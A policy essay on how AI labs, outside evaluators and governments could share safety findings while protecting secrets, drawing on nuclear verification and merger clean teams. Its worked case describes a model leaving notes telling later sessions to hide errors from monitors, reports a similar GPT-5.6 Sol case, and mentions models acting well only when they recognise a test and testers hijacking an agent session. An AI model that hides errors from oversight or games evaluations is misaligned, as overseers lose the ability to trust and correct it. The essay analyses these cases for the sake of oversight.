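Inspectors can sometimes use a device to check a fact without seeing the underlying data. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an instrument for checking sealed containers of plutonium from nuclear weapons. It would measure the radiation, compare it with agreed thresholds and show only a green or red light, because the full measurements could reveal the weapon's design. The project ended before anyone used the instrument in a real inspection.

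The main technical problem was getting both sides to trust the instrument. The host had to be sure it wasn't recording secrets for the inspectors, who needed to know that the host hadn't rigged it to give a passing result. Whichever side was last alone with the instrument could have tampered with it.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this. Suppose both sides accept that one warhead is genuine, and the host claims that a second one is identical. The host aims neutrons at each warhead, with a set of detectors behind it. If a genuine warhead lets *x* neutrons through to a particular detector, the host secretly loads that detector beforehand with *N* − *x* counts. After the test it reads

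(*N* − *x*) + *x* = *N*.

Every detector therefore shows the same number, apart from random noise, and the inspectors learn nothing about *x*. A fake would give different totals. The host could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which warhead. A cheating host then escapes detection at most half the time in one test, and less than once in a thousand times over ten tests. But the method requires one warhead that everybody already accepts as genuine.

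AI evaluators are trying simpler versions of this. Google DeepMind researchers described tests in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts stops a lab from training its model to pass the tests. MINT Research also describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation, a set of techniques for calculating a result while keeping each party's data hidden. The computation itself took just over a minute.

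But the question of trust in the instrument comes up again, because the evaluators have to know that the model they tested is the one the lab uses. Yes-or-no tests also suit narrow questions, such as whether a model answers a certain kind of dangerous request. They are a poor way to discover a behaviour that nobody has thought of yet, because that requires an evaluator to read logs and talk to people.

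A published number can help others check a promise about the pace of development. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has released its base models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress without revealing how the company achieved it. OpenAI suggested that the measure could help pace AI development. It would still show rivals how far ahead or behind they are, and they would have to trust OpenAI's choice of text and its arithmetic.

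### Clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. They need to compare prices, costs and customers to judge whether the deal makes sense, but if they are competitors, exchanging this information before the merger may break competition law. They often appoint a clean team of consultants, lawyers or walled-off staff who see both companies' secrets and pass on only agreed conclusions. The team might report that a merged company would save €40 million a year on transport without revealing what either company pays per lorry.

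The arrangement fails if managers bypass it. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million, which the courts later reduced slightly, for starting to run the Portuguese operator PT Portugal before it had permission. Altice had also received detailed commercial information from PT Portugal without proper safeguards.

When a merger collapses, the clean team's members still know both companies' secrets, so their contracts usually bar them from certain jobs for a while. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise includes cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures in its rules for assessors. The problem is harder for labs than for merging companies. A completed merger makes most of the secrets harmless within months, but rival labs expect to remain rivals, and a clean team that serves them for three years will know things that any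 of them would pay a lot for.

### What already passes between labs and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about AI risks. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and worrying new capabilities. The Forum described these categories publicly but did not release the agreement itself, so outsiders don't know whether members must report anything, or how quickly.

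It is hard to tell how well this works. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether Meta found its misconfigured safety test in August because of the Forum, its testing contractor or news of Anthropic's similar test. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese lab was a member when the agreement began.

Labs and friendly governments share technical flaws more readily. In July 2025, American testers at CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another kind of attack, the weaknesses let the testers take control of the agent's session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI told OpenAI, and the findings became public in September. CAISI and OpenAI wanted the same thing, and the findings didn't involve training secrets.

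The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September, but neither government appears to have published rules on what counts as an incident, who answers, or whether labs must supply the facts. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which countries negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful model for the content of reports. It requires a country whose accident may spread radiation across a border to report the time, place and nature of the release, but not how its reactor works.

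A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. An AI incident would be even more awkward to discuss, because the country reporting it would reveal what its models can do, and the country receiving the report might suspect a trick.

### One dangerous behaviour, four pieces of information

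Suppose that Lab A discovers during internal use that an unreleased model leaves notes for its own later sessions, with instructions to hide errors from the monitoring system. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving similar instructions for future versions during training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model in July 2026 after it found new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The company then used those failures to build new tests.

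Lab A traces the behaviour to a reward it uses in a secret training method. It also finds the same fault in a released model that a government agency and several companies use. A single confidential report would give each recipient information they need, but it would also give most of them information they shouldn't have. Lab A could divide the report into four parts, as in the scheme below, which is an illustration and not any lab's practice.

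| Information | Who receives it | When | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: what the model does, and when | Safety contacts at other labs, government testers, Lab A's embedded evaluator | Within three days | Lab A, or the evaluator if Lab A hasn't done so after 30 days |
| Mitigation: a test for the fault and a way to contain it | The same people, and everyone who runs an affected model | As soon as a first version works | Lab A, once users have had time to apply it and after 90 days at the latest |
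| Affected systems: which models and customers | Those customers, and the regulator | At once | Lab A names the models, but customers decide whether to be named |
| Training method: the reward behind the fault | The embedded evaluator, on Lab A's premises | When the evaluator needs it to check the explanation | Only Lab A |

Lab A warns the affected customers first because they are already exposed. It can tell them to switch off the model's memory even before it understands the cause. It then sends the other labs a description of the behaviour, which usually fits in one paragraph, followed by the test. Most of them won't need to know anything about Lab A's training to run the test on their own models and see whether the same notes appear.

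A clean result won't always be reassuring, because the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Another lab would then want to know whether its own training uses the same kind of reward as Lab A's, but it can't ask Lab A directly without one of them revealing a method. A small clean team, whose members work for none of the labs, could ask each lab about its rewards in confidence and tell those at risk to investigate further.

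The team has to be careful even with yes-or-no answers. If there are only three labs and the team announces that two of them use the reward, Lab B, which doesn't, can infer that Labs A and C do. Answers also reveal more in combination, since ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possible training set-ups. The team should therefore ask few questions, tell each lab only about its own risk, and publish no totals.

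The government testers tell the colleagues who protect the agency's networks about the hazard, but don't name Lab A's other customers. If the model could spread or attack systems abroad, Washington could also tell Beijing what the hazard is and how to recognise it, but nothing else. Lab A still has to meet its own legal deadlines for reporting incidents.

The 90-day limit comes from software security. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI asks outsiders who find flaws in its products to keep the details secret until its security team allows publication, which the company aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI reports flaws it finds in other companies' software privately and usually publishes them only with the owner's consent, though its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows exceptions. In both cases, the owner of the faulty product normally controls the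 publication date. This control is tolerable for an ordinary software bug but less so when other labs may be training models with the same fault, so the evaluator in the table can publish the hazard after 30 days.

### What the published proposals leave out

Several groups have proposed rules for outside evaluation, and they mostly differ over how much an evaluator should see and who sets the limits.

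| Proposal | What evaluators would get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2026 | Access to code and systems like that of an employee studying the same questions | One careless evaluator could expose a lot |
| Apollo Research, October 2026 | Lasting, deep access to check four claims about scheming | Dangers outside the four claims might get less attention |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A scope agreed in advance, and control of their own findings | The lab can agree to a narrow scope |
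| Evaluators' letter, September 2026 | Broad access, control of findings, protection from retaliation | Labs may refuse without a law |
| AVERI, January 2026 | Access that depends on the level of assurance | A company may advertise a low level as if it were a high one |

METR thinks evaluators should ideally be able to use a lab's training code and simulation tools, Mother Jones reported. OpenAI acknowledged that its November agreement with METR was narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research's plan, published on 1 October, concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by OpenAI's former policy research chief Miles Brundage, defined four levels of assurance in a framework with 47 co-authors, according to MINT Research. The lowest is a limited audit over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that should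 work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

AVERI's levels are the most useful of these ideas for a negotiation, because a lab and a government can argue about a level instead of about each document. If they settle on a low level, the public at least knows how little the audit can prove. METR's plan would probably find more unexpected faults. But all five proposals mainly concern what an evaluator can do inside one lab. They would help Lab A's evaluator understand the dangerous notes, but Lab B might still not be warned.

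### Four rules and what they cost

The first rule would keep safety reporting apart from bargaining. Lab A would not withhold information about the hazard until officials offered shorter testing, and officials would not use the hazard to demand a cheaper contract. Different people would handle the two subjects. This is hard to staff when few people understand both, and the separation can't be complete, because officials negotiating the length of tests still need a summary of the hazard. The negotiators should not tell the people handling safety reports anything about either side's negotiating position.

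Labs may doubt that the separation will last. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Lawyers at other labs will notice that an opponent can use a list of incidents against them. Even if a government promises that one agency won't pass reports to its contract negotiators, it usually can't guarantee that no court will ever see them.

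The second rule is to agree on the grounds for redaction before the evaluator starts. A lab might protect weights, training recipes, customers' names and details of unrepaired flaws, and leave everything else unredacted. Negotiating the list would take weeks, and the lab's lawyers would try to make it long, with some justification, since nobody can list a method that researchers haven't invented yet. No list can remove the potential overlap between what labs consider crucial intellectual property and what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs described to Reuters.

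A neutral reader could decide on the disputed passages within, say, ten days. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to its foundation's board committee, which is better than nothing but hardly neutral. An outside reader would be one more person who knows the secrets, so the labs would have to agree on someone they all trust and pay for that person's security.

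A lab gives up much less by letting evaluators disclose that it made redactions. The July trial at OpenAI didn't allow this. Transluce's agreement allows it when redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions, and OpenAI now says it accepts disclosure of major redactions. Labs can fairly object that a visible redaction in a paragraph about memory shows rivals where to look. Evaluators could avoid this by stating how much their conclusions depend on redacted evidence without marking where it was.

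Readers may still learn too little. If METR writes that OpenAI removed important evidence, the public knows to be less confident, but not whether the missing evidence is alarming. The statement also doesn't cover anything the evaluators left out themselves to stay on good terms with the lab. A standard form would help a little, because it is harder to soften an answer to a direct question than to leave out a paragraph. Every evaluator would have to say whether they were refused access they asked for, whether the lab changed the wording, and whether they would have reached a firmer conclusion if the removed material had been published.

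The last rule would give each secret an end date. In the worked case, the hazard becomes public after 30 days and the mitigation after 90. An evaluator's redacted evidence might follow after two years, and a lab's bargaining limits could stay secret until the agreement and any renewal are over. Training methods would have no automatic date, because their value is hard to predict. Somebody has to track these dates, and some will be wrong. A company can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so publishing details of a flaw in such a model may help attackers for as long as people keep using it. A lab should be able to ask for more time, but the neutral reader should decide, and any extension should be limited. Otherwise labs could keep extending their secrets indefinitely.

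End dates for secrecy can also change what people write down. If staff know that an evaluator's notes will be public in two years, they may move frank discussion to a meeting the evaluator doesn't attend. It would be safer to apply the dates to finished reports and the evidence behind them, and to let evaluators destroy their rough notes once any dispute about the report is over.
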